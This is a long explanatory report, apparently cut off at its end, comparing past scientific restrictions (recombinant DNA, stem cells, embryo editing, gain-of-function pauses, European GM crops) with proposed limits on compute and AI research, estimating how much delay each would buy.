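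No more gene-edited babies are known to have been born since He Jiankui's experiment, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, an article in Biopolitical Times, which opposes the technology. The first births came six years after CRISPR was invented, and eight more years have passed since. Many clinics could have tried to repeat the experiment, so He's punishment and his colleagues' disgust probably deterred some people.

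But the technique was also dangerous. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found in 2020 that CRISPR could make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. In June 2026 his team reported a gentler method, base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) explains that the team detected no chromosome damage but still called clinical use premature. Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* quotes Amander Clark, a stem cell scientist in Los Angeles who took no part in the work, as saying that six years earlier she had seen no future for editing human embryos. So for most of the years since 2018, a careful doctor would have waited even without a ban.

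The restrictions may still have slowed the search for a safer method. The 2020 survey found that 23 countries forbade editing embryos even for laboratory research, and only 11 explicitly permitted it. American scientists cannot use federal money for research that destroys embryos. No study has established how long these rules delayed a safer method. The delay was four years if base editing of embryos would have worked by 2022 with ordinary funding, but close to zero if the obstacle was chemistry that nobody understood until recently.

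Privately funded companies are now challenging the taboo. In September 2026, NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* described the New York laboratory of Origin Genomics, which is testing gene editors on donated embryos that carry inherited diseases. Another American company, Preventive, has similar plans. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, calls editing embryos a moral imperative but rules out using it to raise intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. The same article mentions a European survey from July in which supporters of embryo editing outnumbered opponents. But Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* reported that three professional bodies wanted a ten-year worldwide moratorium. They represent people who treat patients with non-heritable gene therapy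 and have much to lose from another scandal.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over gain-of-function research began in 2011, after two teams altered a deadly bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. The term here means making a virus or bacterium more infectious or more harmful to learn how it might evolve. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 flu researchers responded in January 2012 by agreeing to a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year.

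In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause initially stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions.

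For the other 11 projects, the delay could be as long as the pause itself. Ron Fouchier of Rotterdam, who had led one of the ferret experiments, had won approval for further work on bird flu before the pause, but his proposals were then on hold until he could resubmit them. An American funding rule could delay work in the Netherlands because that work depended on American money, while privately funded research could continue. Nobody has compared the whole field's output with that of a similar field, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, so the effect on scientific knowledge is unknown. The value of the research is also disputed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. If he is right, the pause did little harm.

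The current restrictions are much broader. A stricter review policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In June, NIH (2025) announced it was ending support for such research in countries that were of concern or had poor oversight, and suspending other projects. The new policy had not appeared by September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) there was no practical reason for missing the deadline.

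The suspensions reached far beyond pandemic viruses. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology sent NIH a protest on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM 2025). Tuberculosis already spreads from person to person and kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on its treatment could do harm that delaying research on an altered bird flu does not.

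The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes in any biological agent, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs an outside review. The suspensions continue until agencies have set up these reviews and issued their own guidance, which is due within 180 days. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules built around a short list of pathogens.

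The policy still works mainly through public funding. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, though those that ignore it may lose future grants. A privately funded company can therefore continue experiments that a federally funded university has to stop. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research nationwide would require new legislation. Purely computational work, including designing new biological agents with software, remains allowed in most cases.

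### Modified crops in Europe

American farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and the European Union at first seemed ready to follow. In 1998 it approved MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. But the mad cow crisis had damaged trust in food regulators, and from late 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops. A group of governments, including France and Italy, blocked approvals, without a legal ban, until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place.

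Companies cut back early-stage development of new crops in the EU. Applications for field trials there fell by about three-quarters within a few years, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Little changed on farms after the halt ended. MON810 is still the only modified crop that EU farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 each country has been able to forbid cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so. By the late 2010s farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares, with just over 100,000 of those in the EU.

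Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year by not growing genetically modified crops. They assumed that farmers would plant these crops wherever pests or weeds made them worthwhile, and would gain about as much as farmers elsewhere. The estimate covers only farm income, so it omits research that companies never started and any loss to consumers who would rather avoid such food. Even the higher figure is well below 1% of the value of European farm output, so few voters noticed the loss, which helps to explain why the restriction lasted so long.

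Europeans also kept using the products. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, much of it from modified plants in Brazil, Argentina and the United States, and feeds most of it to animals. The restriction moved the farming abroad and delayed cultivation at home by decades, but it hardly changed when the technology became available worldwide. The restriction also affected some countries outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a famine, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

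### Delay or relocation?

Whether a restriction delays work or moves it depends mainly on who remains free to do it.

| Restriction | Who had to obey | Duration | Delay for them | Delay for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA halt and guidelines | Scientists everywhere, then mainly those with public grants | 7 months, then about 6 years of loosening rules | At most 2–3 years, in one participant's judgment | Probably similar |
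| US limits on stem cell funding | Scientists using federal money | 7½ years | Output down by more than half for about 3 years, then a recovery | Unknown, with clear relocation |
| Bans on heritable editing | Clinics in at least 75 countries | Continuing | Unknown | Unknown, because the technique was also unsafe |
| US gain-of-function pause | Scientists using federal money | 38 months | Up to 38 months for 11 projects | Unknown |
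| European limits on modified crops | Seed companies and farmers in the EU | Since 1998 | Decades for most crops | Small, with clear relocation |

Recombinant DNA is the best example of a restriction actually delaying research, because scientists agreed to the moratorium so widely that they had nowhere else to move their work. Such wide agreement was possible because the field was new and its leaders knew one another. The agreement lasted only while scientists feared the research. After years of experiments without harm, some of the people who had called for caution campaigned to abolish the rules.

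Limits on public money take effect quickly, but they mostly constrain people who have no other source of funds. They therefore slow basic research, which few investors will pay for, more than work that is close to a product. Their effect also fades as scientists find donors and partners. In the terms used for AI, the stem cell limits slowed the rate of progress for a few years before it recovered, while the gain-of-function pause was closer to a one-off delay for the projects it stopped.

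Legal bans lasted longest. Germany's law restricted its stem cell research more than Bush's policy restricted America's, and private funding could not get around it. But a national ban does not stop rivals abroad, and the bans that most countries share, on cloned and edited children, cover procedures that were unsafe and that few people wanted. A ban on something safe, profitable and popular would be much harder to maintain, and embryo editing could become such a case if base editing works as well as hoped.

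## Could rules on genetics and brain research change when superhuman intelligence arrives?

Rules on embryos and brain tissue could affect an AI transition by limiting the number of exceptional researchers who work on AI, or by holding back a route to superhuman intelligence that starts from human biology. Either effect requires biology to produce large results before AI does.

### Choosing among embryos

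Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly. Researchers estimate these influences by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. They then add up the estimates for the variants one person carries to get a polygenic score, which predicts how that person's intelligence will compare with other people's. A clinic can have embryos scored the same way. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), it removes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

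In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this would raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. They then simulated ten million couples, according to *My simulated sister is smarter than me* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results. Choosing the better of two embryos gained 4.2 points on average over picking one at random, and choosing the best of ten gained 11.5. By the same arithmetic, choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 19.

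Going from two embryos to ten therefore adds about 7 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only about 7 more. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen explains why in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. An eleventh embryo has a 1-in-11 chance of scoring higher than all of the first ten, but a hundred-and-first has only a 1-in-101 chance of scoring higher than all of the first hundred, and when it does, the margin is usually smaller.

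The assumed spread of 7.5 points was generous. Genetic variation among siblings is about half that in the whole population, so a score that explains a share R² of the variation in IQ has a spread among siblings of about 15 × √(R²/2) points. To reach 7.5, a score would have to explain half the variation in IQ. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* combined two of the best available scores and tracked more than 10,000 people from the age of about 2 to 26. The combined score explained about 12% of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood.

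| Embryos to choose from | Lead of the best embryo, in standard deviations | Gain if the score explains 50% | Gain if the score explains 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.2 points |

Enthusiasts and critics largely agree on these numbers. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for much stronger methods, gives gains of about 2, 6 and 10.5 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gives about 6 points from ten embryos, but as an upper limit, and notes that a person's score can change by more than that when they retake a test.

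The gain may be even smaller. A score can predict well across a population partly because it reflects the advantages of growing up in certain families, and embryos of the same couple share those advantages. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore recommends judging a score by how well it predicts differences between siblings. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original sample. Couples rarely have ten embryos to choose from; Branwen put the usual number at around five. The best embryo may also not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When he modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the best score of 2016, the gain fell from about 3 points to less than 1.

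Branwen doubted that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF to select embryos for intelligence. If 10% of children did come from selected embryos and gained 6 IQ points each, about 1 in 215 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 1 in 740 people without selection. The country would then have about a quarter more potential researchers at that level in each generation. That would be worth having, but selection could not produce anyone beyond the existing human range.

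### Repeated selection and editing

The supply of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection because doctors cannot safely extract many more from one woman. Laboratory-grown eggs would remove this limit and allow a far more powerful method described by Shulman and Bostrom, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory selects the embryos with the best scores, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, crosses these to make new embryos, and repeats the cycle until the gains have accumulated. Several generations of selection would fit into a few years, with nobody born in between.

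Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points. If children gained 60 points on average, more than 80% of them would have IQs above 145, and a thousand of them would include as many such people as 600,000 ordinary births. But this extrapolates far beyond anyone who has ever lived, and nobody knows whether the effects of the genetic variants would still add up. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Avoiding the effects of inbreeding would require either many donors or using some of the selection to counter them.

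The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is turning stem cells into working sperm and eggs. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but they have not done the same in humans. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Branwen guessed in 2016–17 that iterated selection was more than ten years away, possibly several decades, and would cost $1 million to $100 million.

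Editing would avoid the need for many embryos. Branwen's *Embryo Editing* points out that a clinic could edit only the embryo it meant to transfer, then make the same edits to the next one if the first failed to implant. However, each edit would add very little to intelligence, so a large gain would need hundreds of safe edits. Geneticists would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, whereas a genetic score needs only variants that tend to be inherited along with the causal ones.

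### The law in three countries

| Country | Ranking embryos by predicted intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal, with no federal law on which traits parents may choose | Congress stops the drug regulator from considering any trial |
| Britain | Clinics may test only for medical reasons, mainly serious inherited conditions | Illegal |
| China | Clinics may test only for medical reasons | A crime, with up to seven years in prison |

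Some couples use a gap in British law to have their embryos ranked. Patients have a right to their own data, so these couples get their embryos' genetic data from a British clinic and send it to an American company for ranking. Another British rule could matter more in the long run. Clinics may use only eggs and sperm that come from a person's ovaries or testes, so making a child by iterated selection would be illegal even if the method worked perfectly.

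In the United States, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight both began selling embryo rankings in 2025 that included predicted intelligence. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had advised clinics in 2024 not to offer polygenic embryo selection. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer score with choosing them by their appearance under a microscope, and found that the embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. It advised against using such scores on their own in routine care.

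A ban on ranking embryos would currently prevent a gain of at most a few IQ points per affected child. Rules on research have more effect on when superhuman intelligence arrives, because they influence whether anyone learns to make human eggs from stem cells or to edit many genes safely. The US government refuses to fund research that destroys embryos, which affects both kinds of research.

### Copying a brain

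The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings. By its minimum standard, an emulation must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses that connect them, and the neurons' activity at the timescale on which they fire. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an assessment from 2026, divides the task into scanning one particular brain and working out the rules neurons follow. Someone must then pay for the computers to run the emulation.

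A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. To map them, technicians would cut a preserved brain into tens of millions of slices and image each under an electron microscope, which would take one machine about 190,000 years. Faster optical microscopes, combined with a gel that swells the tissue, might reduce the time to 16,000 machine-years and the cost from roughly $100 billion to $4 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030.

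Copying a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly forty years, yet the best simulation of it moves like a worm but cannot learn. Scientists understand how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds much better than how its connections change over hours and days. They cannot watch those changes across an intact brain because the most detailed scans destroy the tissue. A copy with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original person as they would be after long exposure to a drug.

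Running the copy would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022–23. This would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the copy would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain. For the same amount of thinking, that is tens to hundreds of times more expensive than hiring people.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, guessed that the first convincing mouse brain emulation might come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if emulations of smaller animals worked first. He added that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

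Three kinds of rules could delay this work. A human scan needs a brain preserved almost immediately after death, or just before it, so laws on consent, body donation and assisted dying would determine who could take part. Restrictions on animal experiments would slow the work on mouse brains that researchers need for practice, and possibly later work on monkey brains. Rules on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, could restrict experiments on how human neurons change. The 2026 assessment estimated that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, so even a modest burden on each experiment would add up.

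Lack of funding currently limits brain emulation research much more than legal or social restrictions do. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Most of the research a ban would prevent is already not happening because funders have declined to pay for it.

Direct links between brains and computers, another of Vinge's routes, look less promising. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, eyes and ears already take in information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Rules on medical devices could delay implants that help paralysed patients without changing when superhuman intelligence arrives.

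### A human generation against an AI forecast

A child from an embryo selected now would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, though an exceptional student might contribute to research a few years earlier. If a government banned embryo selection for ten years, the first selected children would start research in 2062.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Years of research by selected people before then, without a ban | With a ten-year ban |
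|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0 | 0 |
| 2050 | 0 | 0 |
| 2060 | 8 | 0 |
| 2080 | 28 | 18 |

The ban does not change the capability date in the first two rows, and most people close to AI development expect something like the first row. The 2026 assessment of brain emulation estimates that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) is probably 5 to 10 years away. Clark of Anthropic gave better than even odds that an AI will train its own successor by the end of 2028. If iterated selection became safe in 2040, which is optimistic, the first children born through it would turn 25 in about 2066.

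Biological enhancement looked more competitive with AI when Shulman and Bostrom were writing. *SRG 4* reported in 2014 that AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around mid-century, when a child born in 2014 would be well into a career. Embryo selection has improved since then, but forecasts for human-level AI have moved much earlier.

Brain emulation would not require waiting for anyone to grow up, and advanced AI could do much of the work. The 2026 assessment still estimated that it would take at least about a year after AGI arrives, because neurons need months to mature in a dish and researchers would have to test the method on mice before scanning a person. A slow ethics review could add months, but the transition would already have begun by then.

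Rules on biology could therefore change when superhuman intelligence arrives only if AI turns out to be much harder to build than developers now expect, or if governments stop AI development for decades.

### Halting AI to raise human intelligence first

Some people want the second case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks today's researchers cannot make superhuman AI safe and would not get a second attempt. He proposes an international halt, during which people would use biotechnology to raise human intelligence and leave the problem to their more capable successors. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he said he might allow one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

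Restrictions on biotechnology would affect how long such a halt had to last. If the plan depended on iterated selection, a ten-year delay in developing laboratory-grown eggs would extend the halt by about ten years. The plan would also require many countries to drop their bans on altering embryos while agreeing to a new ban on AI.

The most obvious difficulty is that governments would have to maintain the agreed halt for about 25 years while the children grew up, even if the necessary technology existed today. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but no known treatment makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. Higher intelligence also would not guarantee better judgment, and the parents, companies or states that paid for the first enhanced children might expect the children to serve them.

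More able researchers could also speed up AI. In 2013, MIRI's *New Paper* called it unclear whether iterated selection would help or harm. A more intelligent population might be wiser about AI. But many people can work on different parts of an AI system at once, while making it safe may depend more on a long series of ideas that must be developed in order. If so, adding thousands of talented people would help the builders more than the safety researchers. A strictly enforced halt would weaken this objection, because the new researchers could not legally build frontier AI. Without a halt, anyone who expects slow AI progress and wants more time has a reason to oppose enhancement.

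Brain emulation has a similar problem, according to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. A complete emulation would be very helpful, but a project that got between 5% and 95% of the way there would mostly give AI developers new ideas. The size of this danger is uncertain. Recent AI progress has drawn little on neuroscience, and emulations are not a competitive starting point for building superintelligence, according to the 2026 assessment.

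That assessment found emulation valuable mainly under a worldwide moratorium on AI, but a moratorium would also restrict the AI development and computing power that emulation needs. Experts checking a map of human brain tissue spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, so emulation depends on better AI to trace the connections. A single emulation would also need a data centre of the size a moratorium would be meant to control, so governments would have to license the data centre and verify what it was running.

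## How much delay would limits on computing power and AI research buy?

No government has yet limited how much compute its AI companies may use for research, so nobody can measure the resulting delay as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. The available estimates come from mathematical models of AI progress and range from two days to several years, partly because the modelled rules differ so much and partly because modellers disagree about what AI research needs.

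### Why slower growth in compute slows progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if AI companies could no longer afford to expand their compute as quickly as before. A legal cap would also restrict compute growth. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, and based their forecast on two assumptions.

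The first is that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much compute is worth as much as twice the compute. If Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is efficiency, then

Y = F(A × C)

where F is some function that turns this product, called effective compute, into a time horizon. The second assumption is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, and that good ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If E is experimental compute, then

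growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. "Growth" here and below means a percentage rate.

Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by k%. The growth of a product is the sum of the growth of its parts, so

growth of Y = k × (growth of A + growth of C)

The growth of A comes from the second assumption. When A^β grows more slowly than E^λ, the ratio between them rises and algorithms improve faster. When A^β grows more quickly, algorithms improve more slowly. The two therefore settle at the same rate, which means that

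growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculated that efficiency gets halfway to this balance within months if compute is growing as fast as it has recently. If a company also keeps dividing its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g, and

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

λ and β are constants in the model. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so k must have been constant then too. If k stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Slower compute growth has this effect because a company with less compute trains smaller models and also discovers better algorithms more slowly.

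The result concerns how fast compute grows, and a lasting limit on that growth slows the rate of progress. A single cut instead causes something close to a one-off delay. If a company lost nine-tenths of its compute but kept tripling the rest every year, it would return to its old amount after about two years and then progress at its old speed.

This formula is least accurate for a complete freeze. With g at zero, it predicts no progress, but researchers would keep finding better algorithms for years with the compute they already had, though more and more slowly.

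### The evidence for the model, and its forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether k is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. If k is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. The researchers estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models' directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

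A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which made some sizes use compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the variation explained to 95%.

Whitfill and colleagues did not consider this decisive because it covers only two families. It also tests only the link between training compute and time horizon. The effect of a legal cap on research would depend just as much on the link between experimental compute and better algorithms, which they took from a standard economic model of how people discover ideas.

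One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

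Compute growth might slow even without legal limits because larger projects take longer to prepare, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Renting chips takes almost no time, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one or two years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but these lead times would delay it to about 2035.

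A cap would have less effect if compute growth were going to slow anyway. For example, if growth were going to halve in 2028 without a cap, a law that halved it from 2027 would add only one year of slower growth.

### Where task lengths stand

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

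A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. Models would reach one-month tasks in early 2028 at the average pace of 2019–25, or around the beginning of 2027 at the faster pace METR has measured since 2024. Both dates are earlier than 2029, the date in the no-slowdown forecast.

The estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still said the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

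The doubling time matters more than the exact time horizon for estimating a delay, and it is also more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the older pace.

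A constant k also requires equal multiples of task length to be about equally hard for AI. The statistician Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that this fails for short tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in that easier range, so a forecast based on those years may overestimate the gain from each increase in compute. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to what Whitfill and colleagues need, which is reassuring because current models are well past that point.

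A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could do for its staff with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the METR trend implied. If Naam is right, transformative AI is further away than the trend implies, and a lasting limit on compute growth would delay it longer.

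### A sudden tenfold cut

In July 2026 a forecaster estimated how much an AI company would slow down if it abruptly lost 90% of its research compute, which includes the compute for experiments, automated researchers and training. The forecaster used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The company would progress about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) than one whose compute stopped growing on the same day but did not shrink. If the company with constant compute needed six months to reach its next milestone, the company that lost compute would need three years.

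Accounting for past training is the hard part of the calculation. Suppose a company has built up 100 units of effective compute in its best model and is adding 10 units a month. After a tenfold cut, it adds only 1 unit a month, but it still has the model.

Dividing the 100 units by ten as well would exaggerate the slowdown. The company's best model would become much less capable overnight, as if someone had deleted it and the company had to start again on the smaller budget.

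A better algorithm improves a model only when the company spends compute on training with it. After the cut, doubling the efficiency of training turns 1 new unit a month into 2, but it doesn't double the 100 units the model already has. The opposite mistake is to keep all 100 units and multiply them by every later improvement in algorithms. The same doubling would then take the model from 100 units to 200 without any further training, and the cut would appear to slow progress by only about half, or less.

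The rate of progress therefore falls tenfold at first and then partly recovers, as better algorithms increase what each month of training adds. It settles when effective compute is growing as fast as algorithmic efficiency. If research effort falls by a factor r when compute falls tenfold, the final slowdown is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, if research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, the slowdown would be only fourfold, the same as the fall in research effort. The larger β is, the closer the slowdown comes to the full tenfold, because a company with fewer chips needs more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability. With a sixfold slowdown, its algorithms at each milestone have to be about 1.7 times as efficient as those of the company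 that kept its chips.

The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are improving today, and another is how strongly research effort depends on experimental compute. The AI Futures Project estimated the second by polling AI researchers, whose answers might not hold for a change as large as tenfold. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, while real companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch. Starting over would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut might slow progress more than estimated.

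ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. This is compatible with a sixfold slowdown, because the company keeps the capability it has and the cut affects how long the next step takes.

How much delay a sixfold slowdown adds also depends on when it begins. If the remaining progress would otherwise take a year, the slowdown adds five years. If AI is already doing most of the research and the remaining progress would take two months, it adds ten months.

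### Rules that companies and governments are considering

No one has proposed a tenfold cut as a first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop and proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

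Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also put off pretraining its next model, once planned for November, until January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each of these measures. The first three rows below come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

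| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
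| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

A 14-day wait delays progress far more than a six-week delay to pretraining because it recurs with every model and slows the research itself. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models. They can use what they learn when pretraining starts, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thought the model's estimate of the resulting delay was slightly too low.

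During a waiting period, researchers have to keep working with an older model. A 75-day wait sets research back by about a week if the new model would make research 10% faster, and by more than five weeks if it would make research twice as fast. These delays add up from one model to the next and grow as AI does more of the research, so a waiting period delays the automation of white-collar work by about twice as long as it delays the automation of AI research, which comes earlier.

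Lifland assumed the 60–90 day wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could split a large improvement into several small ones and use each immediately, the rule would cause much less delay.

The modelled days also leave out the purpose of Anthropic's pretraining delay, which Amodei said had allowed the company to move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A critic at Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, but still believed that something had moved, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts alignment and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts, so the real delay also depends on how broadly the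 company applies the exemption.

The AI Futures Project had proposed a stricter rule in July, which would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Like any waiting period, this would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a large effect if AI begins to accelerate research sharply. The group suggested that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule, since they would expect it to have almost no effect.

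### Limiting the share of compute for research

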